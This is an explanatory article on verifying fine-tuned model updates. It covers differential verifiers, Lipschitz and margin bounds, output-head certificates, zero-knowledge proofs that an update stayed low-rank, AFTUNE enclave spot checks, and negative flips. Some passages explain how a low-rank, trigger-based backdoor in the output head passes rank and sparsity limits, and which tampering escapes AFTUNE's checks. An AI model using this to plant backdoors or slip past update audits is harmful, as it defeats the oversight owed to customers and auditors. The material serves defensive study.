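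### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so one factor of every product is a known constant. In a transformer's attention layers, both factors depend on the input. For each token (a word or part of a word), the layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of tokens, converts the scores into proportions with softmax, and uses those proportions to average the values.

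Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k can each lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Their product qk forms a saddle-shaped surface, and the verifier needs a plane above it. One valid plane is 2q, because k is never more than 2. Another is 2k. At q = 2 and k = 0, the true product is 0, but the first plane gives 4. The second plane is exact there, but it gives 4 instead of 0 at q = 0 and k = 2. Each attention score sums many such products, so the errors accumulate.

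To compare two models, a verifier could split the difference between their products:

q₁k₁ − q₂k₂ = q₁(k₁ − k₂) + (q₁ − q₂)k₂.

This is exact, like the rule for ordinary layers. If all the entries lie between 0 and 2 and the two models' entries differ by at most 0.01, the products differ by at most 0.04, so tracking the difference should still help. But each term on the right multiplies two uncertain numbers, so the verifier needs new approximations to carry the result forward accurately.

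*DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) deals with a similar problem in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed each step's result into the next. One common type, the LSTM, controls what it stores by multiplying smooth functions of uncertain inputs. The paper's tool, DiffRNN, bounds the resulting surfaces by solving small optimisation problems. The researchers then used a separate solver for non-linear formulas to prove the bounds sound.

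The DiffRNN paper also repeated the test of comparing a network with itself. POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, could not prove any bound below 2.0 on the difference between two identical networks, while DiffRNN could prove any bound above zero. On compressed networks for recognising digits and human activities, DiffRNN was on average 2.73 times as accurate as POPQORN and 60 per cent faster. It gives a worst-case guarantee over the chosen input region, but it was not designed for attention.

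### Verifying a small transformer

Some verifiers do handle attention, but they check one model at a time. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bound on a product by combining the two planes. In the example above, qk lies below both 2q and 2k, so it also lies below the smaller of the two. That minimum is no longer a flat plane, but it equals

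2q − ReLU(2q − 2k).

The verifier can now use methods developed for ReLUs, which give a blended plane, (1 − α) × 2q + α × 2k, where α is between 0 and 1. One version of the tool BuFFeT chooses α by a simple rule. A slower version searches for values of α that make the final proof succeed.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on classifiers that label a sentence as positive or negative, trained on the SST and Yelp datasets. They used transformers with one, two, three or six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Even the six-layer networks have fewer than ten million weights, not counting those that convert words into numbers. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to find how far the numerical representation of a single word could move without changing the label.

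For the six-layer networks, the slower version certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by the previous best method. It took an average of 974 seconds on an SST task, compared with 11 seconds for that method. The guarantee is worst-case, but it concerns one classifier's robustness and doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed that classifier. A difference proof for the same network would also have to track the second model.

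### Normalisation and text

Softmax combines exponentials with division, and both need approximations that a ReLU verifier does not have. Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread. If the spread is close to zero, the division can turn a tiny change in the list into a large one. A small added constant, often 0.00001, prevents division by zero, but a bound that relies only on this constant must still allow a gain of 1/√0.00001, or about 316. Liu and colleagues' one- to six-layer transformers avoid this problem because their normalisation leaves out the division.

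Even a change of activation function can require new mathematics. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with smooth activations to a version that uses polynomials instead, which meant deriving and proving a new approximation for that combination.

The input region is also harder to define for text, because a sentence changes by whole tokens, whereas the pixels of an image can change gradually. Verifiers such as BuFFeT therefore let a word's embedding move continuously. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word may contain few other meaningful words. A proof can cover infinitely many embeddings that no text produces and still miss an ordinary paraphrase.

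Checking every possible text isn't feasible either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Longer answers are also a problem, because a language model adds each token it generates to its input. Once the updated model generates a different token from the original, the two models have different inputs, so a differential proof that starts from a difference of zero no longer applies to the rest of the answer.

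### How differences grow with depth

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y in the region. When one layer feeds into the next, multiplying their constants gives an upper bound on the combined effect. If each of 32 layers can double a difference, the bound for all of them is 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

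| Maximum gain per layer | Bound after 32 layers | Largest initial difference that keeps the final bound within 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 0.0047 |
| 1.5 | 431,000 | 0.00000023 |
| 2 | 4.3 billion | 0.000000000023 |

With a gain of 2, the bound allows a difference of one millionth entering the first layer to grow to about 4,300 at the output. A real network would reach this limit only if the difference leaving each layer pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Large models usually tolerate rounding to 8 bits with little loss of quality, so their typical behaviour is much less sensitive than the bound allows. A worst-case proof still has to rule out this alignment across layers.

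Differential verifiers such as VeryDiff do better than this simple product because they track the direction of a difference and the state of each neuron. But their approximation errors still pass through every later layer, so the largest certificates tend to concern the last layer.

### What low rank does and does not buy

LoRA changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices. For an input v, the change to the layer's output is BAv. With rank 8, Av contains eight numbers, so the change can vary in at most eight directions, even if the layer's output has thousands of entries. A differential verifier could in principle represent the change with eight variables.

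That advantage may not last beyond the first adapted layer. Attention and other non-linear operations can spread the difference into many more directions, and later adapters add their own changes. Low rank also doesn't limit the size of an update, since doubling every number in B doubles the change but leaves the rank at 8. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) gives proofs that an update stayed within limits on norm, rank or sparsity. These proofs bound the change in the model's weights, but they don't bound the change in its behaviour.

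Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to get from one to the other with a margin argument. If moving the weights by a distance d changes the safety measure by at most L × d, a model with safety margin m remains safe after any update smaller than m/L. The check takes very little compute, since it only requires measuring the distance between two sets of weights, but finding a valid L is difficult.

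For a LoRA-tuned transformer, Scrivens bounds the output change by adding up the contributions of the layers. Each contribution is

(layer's sensitivity to its adapter) × (size of the adapter change) × (product of the later layers' gains).

The adapters' effects add up instead of multiplying one another, which is an improvement, but each effect is still multiplied by the gains of all later layers. In a 28-layer model with a gain of 2 per layer, the factor for a change in the first layer is 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

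Scrivens calculates that about 2.3 fine-tuning steps would fit within the safe distance for a network with the dimensions of a 28-layer, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This calculation appears to omit the product for the later layers, because the listed safe distances match 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by the layer's own sensitivity. Including that product could make the permitted update far too small to be useful.

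The paper's experiment on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, uses an estimated constant instead. Scrivens counted an update as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. He tried 100 random directions to estimate how quickly perplexity changed, then multiplied the result by five as a safety margin. All 50 test updates within the chosen distance were safe, but random directions among 147,456 adapter weights may miss a much more harmful one. Scrivens describes the guarantee as conditional on the estimate, and claims an unconditional one only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters. The GPT-2 result is therefore empirical unless someone proves the constant is valid.

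A companion study, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), applied the distance check to Qwen2.5-7B during 200 steps of LoRA training. If an update stayed close enough to the last approved checkpoint, the method accepted it without testing. Otherwise, it ran a full test using a set of safety prompts. With ten prompts, it needed 42 full tests, all of which passed, and testing took about 21 minutes instead of 100. With 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, 20 of the 49 full tests failed.

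The shortcut saved time in both runs, but the failures show how much the verdict depended on the choice of prompts. Passing is evidence about the chosen prompts, but it doesn't prove anything about the model's other outputs. In the first run, the weights moved a total of 234 times the permitted radius. A single certificate for the starting model would have covered only a small part of the training, so the method had to keep approving new checkpoints.

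### Certifying edits to the last layer

A transformer's output head is the last matrix in the model. It computes a score for each possible next token from the numbers produced by the earlier layers, called features. No later layer can amplify a change to the head, so the margin argument becomes practical even for a large model.

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses it to find weights in the head that can change sign or become zero without changing the predicted token. For each token, the paper adds up the largest effects that the permitted edits could have on that token's score. The prediction is safe if, for every other token, the possible changes to its score and the predicted token's score add up to less than the gap between the two scores.

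In a GPT-2 experiment, Eamaz and Soltanalian certified all combinations of 50,623 sign flips on a fixed list of 23,735 contexts, without testing each combination separately. The guarantee covers the worst case across the permitted edits and listed contexts, but it does not automatically apply to other text.

They then certified 27,550 weights in the output head of OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. The certificate keeps the expert and router weights fixed. It covers 2²⁷⁵⁵⁰ possible patterns of sign flips, but the editable weights are only about four in every million of the model's roughly seven billion.

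To extend the result to new text, Eamaz and Soltanalian checked 8,192 fresh passages under two compression settings for the model's cache, which stores results from earlier tokens. Four passages failed under one setting and six under the other. From these counts, they derived upper bounds of 0.217 and 0.260 per cent on the probability that any permitted edit changes a required prediction on a new passage. The paper's full set of bounds holds with 98.33 per cent confidence. The guarantee therefore covers every permitted edit but is only statistical for new text, and the test checked only short continuations.

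The method also worked on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model without separate experts. It certified 21,874 output-head weights, with bounds of 0.121 and 0.292 per cent under the two cache settings. These results are useful for pruning or for tolerating faults in stored weights, but much less so for fine-tuning, which can change weights throughout the model and is often meant to change its predictions.

Certifying the other layers separately would not solve the problem. Eamaz and Soltanalian explain that changing one layer of an ordinary network changes the inputs to the next, so a local check of the next layer may no longer apply. They prove an exception for mixture-of-experts models in which the routing stays fixed and the loss on each input depends on only one expert. Models that combine several experts for each token need a joint proof.

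### Bounding the average change

Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, avoid the product over layers by running both complete models and comparing the features that reach their output heads. Their method bounds the difference in average cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the correct tokens. It works for quantised models and for models fine-tuned with LoRA. When the two models' features have the same coordinates, as they normally do after such an update, the bound is

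loss difference ≤ K × √((ρ₁ − ρ₂)² + 2ρ₁ρ₂(1 − Ω)) + γ.

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the typical sizes of the two models' features, and Ω measures how closely the features match apart from their overall size. K is the largest distance between the output-head weights of any two tokens. The last term, γ, accounts for changes to the head and is zero if fine-tuning leaves the head frozen.

If both feature sizes are 10 and Ω is 0.99, the first term is about 1.41K. Raising Ω to 0.9999 reduces the mismatch a hundredfold but this term only tenfold, to 0.14K. Lin and Sun acknowledge that the bound is much larger than the real loss difference, especially when the models are very similar. One reason is that it assumes the maximum sensitivity for every token, although most predictions are much less sensitive.

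The bound is still useful for ranking updates. Its average rank correlation with the measured loss difference was 0.875 across quantised versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.831 for LoRA checkpoints, where 1 would mean the same order. Eight reference sequences were enough for the bound to recover the full-set ranking, while the directly measured loss difference needed more than a hundred. The bound's separate terms can also help an engineer find the cause of a problem, such as damage to the output head during quantisation.

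PRISM's guarantee covers only an average over its reference examples. Lin and Sun used 512 examples per benchmark for quantised models and 256 for LoRA. Extending the bound to new data requires independent random examples, a limit on how much the loss can differ on any one of them, and an allowance for sampling error. On the reference set itself, an engineer can measure the loss difference directly, so the looser bound adds little assurance there.

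Rare failures can also have little effect on an average. If an update raises the loss by 10 on one token in 10,000 and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by only 0.001. Statistical audits such as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) instead examine changes on individual test items.

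## Can an outsider check that an update stayed within declared limits?

The verifiers in the earlier sections need access to the weights of at least one of the two models, but customers and auditors often have neither. When a company sells fine-tuning as a cloud service, the customer sends in data and can use the resulting model only through the company's interface, because the weights are a trade secret. The company may promise that it trained only a small adapter on a model that an auditor had already checked, but the customer can't inspect the weights to confirm this.

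*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, April 2026) describes a service that is allowed to make only LoRA updates of rank 4 or less. The service claims to have complied but has made a rank-20 change that inserts a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Shang and Chen's remedy is the succinct model difference proof, which lets the service prove that two secret sets of weights differ only in a permitted way and is much shorter than the weights.

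### Commitments and zero knowledge

The service first publishes a commitment to each model, a short code computed from the weights and a random number. The code is binding, meaning the service can't later find different weights that match it, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the weights from it. Commitments are often built with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint.

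The service then proves a statement about the committed weights in zero knowledge, so the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, a program that has never seen the weights must be able to produce fake transcripts that nobody can tell apart from real ones. A real transcript therefore can't contain useful information about the weights. A dishonest prover can't use the same method to cheat, because the program has advantages that a real prover lacks, such as knowing the verifier's random choices in advance.

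Soundness is slightly weaker here than in the earlier sections, because a cheating service could get a false claim accepted, though only by breaking the cryptography or being extremely lucky.

### Proving that a change has low rank

Suppose an update changes a small weight matrix by 1 and 2 in the first row and by 3 and 6 in the second. The second row is three times the first, so the change has rank 1. It is the product of a column (1, 3) and a row (1, 2). Shang and Chen turn each matrix into a polynomial whose coefficients are the matrix entries. For this change, the polynomial is

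1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).

A rank-1 change is always the product of one factor in X and one factor in Y. A change of rank r or less is a sum of at most r such products.

The service commits to the polynomials of both models and to the factors. The verifier waits for these commitments before picking a random point, such as X = 2 and Y = 5. The service reveals the value of each polynomial there, with a short proof that the value matches the commitment. The factors give 7 × 11 = 77. The updated model's value minus the reference model's value is also 77, so the check passes.

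Now suppose the last entry changed by 7 instead of 6. The change then has rank 2, so no single product can equal its polynomial. If the service uses the same factors anyway, the two sides differ by XY, which is 10 at the chosen point, and the verifier rejects the proof. The proof would pass only if X or Y were zero.

A false claim passes with probability at most D/q, where D is the degree of the polynomial and q is the number of values the verifier can choose from for each variable. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, D is 8,190. The cryptography that Shang and Chen specify gives the verifier more than 10⁷⁶ values to choose from, so the probability is below one in 10⁷². For a rank-8 limit, the verifier needs 18 values per matrix, however large the matrix is.

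The service must commit to the factors before it learns the point, because otherwise it could choose factors that match only at that point. In practice, the service derives the point by hashing its commitments, which removes the need for a live exchange.

The test is exact, so rounding could make an honest update fail. For example, the column (1, 0.3) times the row (1, 0.3) gives a rank-1 matrix whose last entry is 0.09, and rounding that entry to 0.1 raises the rank to 2. Merging a LoRA adapter into 16-bit weights rounds every entry, so the service would have to keep the adapter separate or store the merged weights precisely enough. The protocol as written also leaks a little information. Each revealed value is a combination of secret weights, so someone could use it to test a guess at the full weights.

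### Limits on sparsity and size

To prove that an update changed at most k weights, the service commits to a hidden list of the changes. The verifier multiplies every weight by a random number, adds up the results for each model, and checks that the difference between the two totals matches the one implied by the list. An undeclared change goes unnoticed with probability 1/q, and repeating the check lowers that probability.

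When the limit is on the update's size, the service gives each weight change a random plus or minus sign, adds them up, and proves that the sum is below a threshold. It repeats this with new random signs. The sums tend to be about as large as the update's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared changes).

This proof is the weakest of the three. The inequality that Shang and Chen cite shows that permitted updates rarely exceed the threshold, but soundness requires that oversized updates usually exceed it. With 100 sums and an allowed error of 1 per cent, their formula puts the threshold at about 4.5 times the permitted norm. If the changes are spread over many weights, an update of twice the permitted norm would fail about 93 per cent of the time, but one 10 per cent over the limit would fail only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Shang and Chen report near-certain detection of any update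 more than 10 per cent over the limit, which doesn't follow from that threshold.

A service can also chain proofs across successive updates, but the permitted changes add up. Ten rank-8 updates can produce a rank-80 change even though each one complies, so a policy also needs to limit the total change from the reference model.

### Cost, and a claimed lower bound

Shang and Chen's prototype took 8.2 minutes on one GPU to produce a proof for a transformer with seven billion parameters. The proof was 3.8 MB and took 310 milliseconds to check. For ResNet-50, a much smaller network, the prototype took 12 seconds to produce a proof. A general-purpose proof of the same difference would exceed 1 GB. Shang and Chen still regard models of 70 billion parameters or more as an engineering challenge.

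They also claim that short proofs need structured limits such as these. Their theorem covers policies that let any weights change, up to a fixed fraction of all n weights. According to the theorem, a proof of compliance with such a policy must have a length proportional to n to hold statistically, meaning even against a service with unlimited computing power.

Shang and Chen use communication theory to argue that a compliance proof can't be short. In their setup, Alice and Bob each hold a string of n symbols and must find out from a single message whether their strings differ in few places or many. Shang and Chen argue that a short proof would give Alice and Bob a short message that settles this, and that no such message can exist.

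The argument has gaps. Producing the proof requires both models, but Alice and Bob hold only one each. Under the theorem, the verifier can also see both sets of weights, and so could count the changes without any proof. The bound is therefore better treated as a conjecture. Even if it is true, it doesn't rule out short proofs that assume limited computing power, as Shang and Chen acknowledge. Their own constructions make that assumption.

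### Checking the training run with AFTUNE

A difference proof doesn't show how the service arrived at the new weights. The service could have skipped half the training the customer paid for and still made a low-rank change.

One solution is to prove how the model was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a zero-knowledge proof that a model came from a declared starting point, dataset and training procedure. The method is designed mainly for LoRA and similar adapters. Proofs of training can be slow to produce, however. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang describe another system that needs about 250 seconds per LoRA step on a model with 13 billion parameters, or nearly three days for 1,000 steps. They also note that existing systems replace the GPU's floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic,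 so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the actual training.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, first published in March 2026) uses spot checks instead. Its system, AFTUNE, relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is an isolated part of a processor. The enclave runs code that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and signs a record of what it ran. The enclave used in the tests had 16 GB of memory, too little to train a large model, so the provider trains on ordinary GPUs and the enclave later repeats small pieces of the work.

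In AFTUNE, the provider publishes a hash of the base model before any contract, and the customer hashes its own training data. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and the weights at the start and end of each block, and sends the customer hashes of both.

After training, the customer picks some blocks to check. For each one, the enclave confirms that the saved numbers match their hashes, repeats the computation, and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer learns only whether each block passed.

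The provider computes these hashes itself, so it could hash false numbers. But the output of one block is the input of the next, and the chain starts from the base model and the customer's data, which are already fixed. A false number must therefore show up as a wrong computation in at least one block. If tampering affects k blocks and the customer checks a randomly chosen share π of all blocks, the chance of catching it is about

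1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

The provider must not know which blocks the customer will check until it has sent all the hashes. Jin and colleagues calculate these chances for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 2,048 examples with blocks of four layers by eight steps:

| Tampering | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skipping half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
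| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

For poisoned data, checking only the blocks where the data enter raises the chance of detection to 97.8 per cent at a sampling rate of 10 per cent. A single edit to a few layers is the hardest change to detect. It affects only one block, so the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked. If the customer misses that block, the later blocks still pass, because they start from the edited weights and their own computations are correct. AFTUNE is therefore much better at catching a provider that does less work than it should than one that makes a single targeted change.

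Saving the records slowed full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B by 21 per cent, from 62.8 to 76.1 seconds, and the records took up 146 GB. With AdamW, an optimiser that stores extra numbers for each weight, the slowdown was 33 per cent and the records took up 207 GB. Saving records slowed LoRA training by 16 per cent, and they still took up 115 GB because the provider had to save the numbers passing between layers. At 146 GB per 2,048 examples, a run on 100,000 examples would produce about 7 TB of records.

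Each check took 48 seconds in the enclave. The run has at least 128 blocks, so checking all of them would take more than an hour and a half of enclave time for just over a minute of training. The checks can run in parallel and don't use the GPUs.

AFTUNE can also check individual answers, which is important because a provider could train a model honestly and then serve customers a different one. A difference proof does not rule this out, because it covers the committed weights, which may not be the weights the server runs. Jin and colleagues found that when answers are computed in a common 16-bit format, normal rounding errors could be large enough to hide deliberate tampering. They recommend at least 32-bit precision for these checks.

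All of this depends on the enclave being secure. The published hash also shows only that training started from a particular base model, not that the model was safe. An auditor who checked the model's safety would have to confirm that its hash matches the published one.

### Obeying the rule and behaving as before

An update can stay within its declared limits and still greatly change a model's behavior. For example, a rank-1 change to a language model's output head can raise the score of one token when the model's features contain a particular pattern, such as one produced by a trigger phrase. If the change adds 50 to that token's score when the phrase is present and nothing otherwise, the model will almost certainly produce the token in response to the phrase and behave normally the rest of the time. This backdoor passes any rank limit that allows an update at all. It may also pass a sparsity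 limit, because it alters only one row of the matrix.

Shang and Chen argue that backdoors and the removal of safety training typically require larger, higher-rank or more widespread changes than ordinary fine-tuning. They accept that an attacker who stays within the limits may still cause harm, and they also recommend behavioural testing. To leave room for legitimate updates, their suggested norm limit is two to three times what legitimate fine-tuning produces, and an attacker can make changes up to that limit.

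Updates made in good faith can also be harmful. The LoRA updates that eroded a chat model's safety training in the SafeAnchor experiments were low-rank by design, so a rank limit set to match each adapter would have allowed all of them. Lipschitz bounds could in principle turn a norm limit into a limit on behaviour, but the bounds available for deep transformers are far too loose.

AFTUNE has the same limitation, because it checks only that the provider carried out the agreed training. If the customer's own data weaken the model's refusals, the agreed training produces a model with weaker refusals and still passes every check. Reading the data first may not reveal the problem, since narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects.

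An update rule constrains behaviour if it is derived from a proof about behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues derive such rules by certifying boxes of weights, which set an interval for each weight so that every model inside the box keeps a guaranteed accuracy. A provider could commit to its updated weights and prove in zero knowledge that each one lies within its interval. An outsider who trusts the box's certificate would then have the accuracy guarantee without seeing the weights. A classifier with 2,000 weights would need 2,000 small range proofs. The obstacle for a whole language model is that nobody has yet certified a useful box of that size.

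## Why does an improved model get some old answers wrong, and can training prevent it?

An update can stay within every declared limit and raise a model's average accuracy while still replacing correct answers that users relied on with wrong ones. A negative flip is an input that the reference model answers correctly and the updated model answers wrongly, and a positive flip is the reverse.

### Counting flips

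Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test inputs. The positive flip rate works the same way. Inputs that both models get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on the difference in accuracy, so

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent. Positive flips must then outnumber negative flips by 2 per cent of all inputs, but the negative flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 8 per cent. It is 0 if the updated model fails only on inputs that the reference model also got wrong. It is 8 per cent if all the updated model's failures are new, in which case 10 per cent of inputs are positive flips. If the two models' errors are independent, the updated model fails on 8 per cent of the inputs that the reference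 model got right, so the negative flip rate is 0.90 × 0.08, or 7.2 per cent.

Real models share many errors because they learn from similar data and some inputs are hard for all of them. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the measured flip rate by the rate expected if the models' errors were independent. When they trained the same image classifier twice, the ratio was about 30 per cent. At that ratio, the update in the example would turn about 2.2 per cent of answers from right to wrong, which is still slightly more than the gain in accuracy.

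### Why retraining changes answers

Training starts from random weights, and separate runs can end with very different weights but almost the same average error. The usual training loss measures performance across all the examples, so it does not favor one set of mistakes over another.

The clearest evidence comes from two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their initial weights. Both reached 78.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the validation images. Because their accuracies were equal, replacing one network with the other would correct as many answers as it broke. Yan and colleagues put the negative flip rate, the share of images whose answers change from right to wrong, at 5.2 per cent.

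Starting both models from the same weights doesn't prevent negative flips. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from one pretrained model on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs, and 7.8 per cent of the test images were negative flips. They also found negative flips when they fine-tuned the old model on new data.

A much better model can still get inputs wrong that the old model got right. Replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate of 3 per cent. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2 to 25.9 per cent, but the new network made about one new mistake for every two old ones it corrected.

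Negative flips tended to occur on images with high estimated uncertainty, as we would expect if retraining shifts the boundaries between classes. But many uncertain images did not flip, so uncertainty alone predicted negative flips poorly.

### Focal distillation

Distillation trains a new model to reproduce an older model's outputs. This reduces negative flips, but it also teaches the new model the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' remedy, focal distillation, puts more weight on the examples that the old model got right. For each training example, the loss is

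−ln p + (α + β × c) × D.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where p is the probability that the new model gives the correct class. D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the version that worked best here, D is half the squared distance between the two models' class scores. If the old scores are 3 and 0 and the new ones are 2 and 1, D is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. With α = 1 and β = 5, this adds 6 to the loss if the old model was right and 1 if it was wrong.

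Yan and colleagues tested several methods on ResNet-18, training it twice on ImageNet. The old network's error rate was 30.24 per cent, except in the ensemble test, where it was 26.07 per cent.

| Method | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on examples the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary distillation (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
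| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 percentage points. Ordinary distillation achieved more than half of that reduction, and much of the benefit therefore comes simply from copying the old model. The balance between the weights also matters, since raising β to 20 increased the error rate to 33.55 per cent and the flip rate to 6.94 per cent, worse than with no remedy. Giving the old model's successes extra weight in the ordinary loss was unreliable, and on iNaturalist it raised the flip rate from 7.8 to 11.1 per cent.

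An ensemble averages the class scores of several separately trained networks. Averaging cancels some of the random differences between training runs, so two ensembles tend to agree more than two single networks do. The flip rate kept falling as Yan and colleagues added networks, even after accuracy had levelled off. But both the old and the new model must be ensembles, and an ensemble of 16 networks needs 16 times the computation for each answer. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large systems and treat ensembles as a target for methods that need less computation.

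### Old mistakes that survive

Focal distillation still pulls the new model towards the old one where the old one was wrong, because α is 1. Setting α to 0 removes that pull, but the flip rate was still 5.25 per cent with α = 0 and β = 1. Yan and colleagues suggest that a new model must learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples to avoid negative flips.

The cost shows up in the positive flips, which follow from the published error rates and the formula for the change in accuracy:

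| Update | Training | Negative flips | Positive flips | New error rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same network retrained | Ordinary | 6.4% | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| | Focal distillation | 2.4% | 2.1% | 30.5% |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 4.9% | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| | Focal distillation | 2.9% | 6.6% | 26.5% |
| Larger network and more data | Ordinary | 3.6% | 15.1% | 23.8% |
| | Focal distillation | 2.4% | 10.2% | 27.9% |

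When the new network was about as accurate as the old one, focal distillation prevented about as many corrections of old mistakes as new mistakes. With a larger network and more data, it prevented more than four corrections for every new mistake it prevented. A new mistake would have to do over four times as much harm as an uncorrected old one to justify that. Yan and colleagues describe the method's increase in error as slight, but in this case it was about four percentage points. The old networks in this last comparison differed slightly, so its figures are approximate.

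Ensembles avoid this pull because the new ensemble isn't trained to imitate the old one. When Yan and colleagues replaced an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks with one of ResNet-50 networks, the new ensemble corrected about 3.4 old mistakes for each new one it made, compared with 1.9 for single networks trained in the ordinary way.

Wrong training labels create a further risk. If the old model agrees with a wrong label, focal distillation treats the answer as correct and gives it the higher weight.

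### Robustness flips

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of negative flips to such attacks. A robustness negative flip occurs when no permitted alteration of an input fools the old model but at least one fools the new model. For example, an updated malware detector could miss a disguised file that the old one caught, even though the new detector resists more attacks overall.

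Measuring these flips requires a separate attack on each model, because an alteration designed for one may not work on the other. The count depends on how good the attacks are. Missing a weakness in the old model can make an old problem look new, while missing one in the new model can leave a real flip uncounted.

Angioni and colleagues first combined focal distillation with adversarial training, which searches for a damaging alteration of each training example and trains the model on it. They found that this did little to prevent robustness flips. Their main method, RCAT, starts from a third model that someone has already trained to be more accurate and robust. For each altered example x′, it minimises

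γ × (classification loss) + α × D(new, improved) + β × c × D(new, old).

Here D compares two models' scores on x′, c is 1 if the old model classifies x′ correctly, and γ is 1 − α − β. Training therefore pushes the new model to match the improved model everywhere, but to match the old model only where the old model resists the attack. This removes the pull towards the old model's mistakes that remains in focal distillation.

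In experiments on image classifiers, updates that improved both accuracy and robustness still caused flips of both kinds, and RCAT controlled them better than the competing methods. RCAT needs an improved model to start from, and searching for attacks during training adds a lot of computation.

### An old index and the people who use the model

An image search engine stores an embedding of each picture and compares the embedding of each new query with the stored ones. Suppose the old model represents cats as (1, 0) and dogs as (0, 1), and a retrained model does the reverse. Each model separates the animals perfectly, but a cat query embedded by the new model would retrieve dogs from the old index. Rebuilding the index fixes this, but the new model has to process every stored picture.

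Backward-compatible training, which Yantao Shen and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the new model's embeddings work with the old index, but it does not keep individual answers the same. When Yan and colleagues tested it on retrained ResNet-18 networks, the negative flip rate was 6.39 per cent, compared with 6.44 per cent without it.

People also adapt to a model's weaknesses. Suppose a reviewer knows exactly which inputs a 90-per-cent-accurate model gets wrong and corrects them all, so the final decisions contain no errors. An update then raises accuracy to 92 per cent, with errors independent of the old ones. If the reviewer keeps checking the same inputs, they miss the negative flips, and the accuracy of the final decisions falls to 92.8 per cent. Real reviewers know much less about a model's errors, so the loss would be smaller. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, warn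 that negative flips reduce users' trust, but they do not test this claim.

### Flips in language-model updates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips in five updates to open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They divide the number of negative flips by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives higher rates than Yan and colleagues' method of dividing by all questions. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, for example, the new model got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. That is 29.3 per cent of the questions the old model got right, but 12.2 per cent of all 3,000 questions.

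The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
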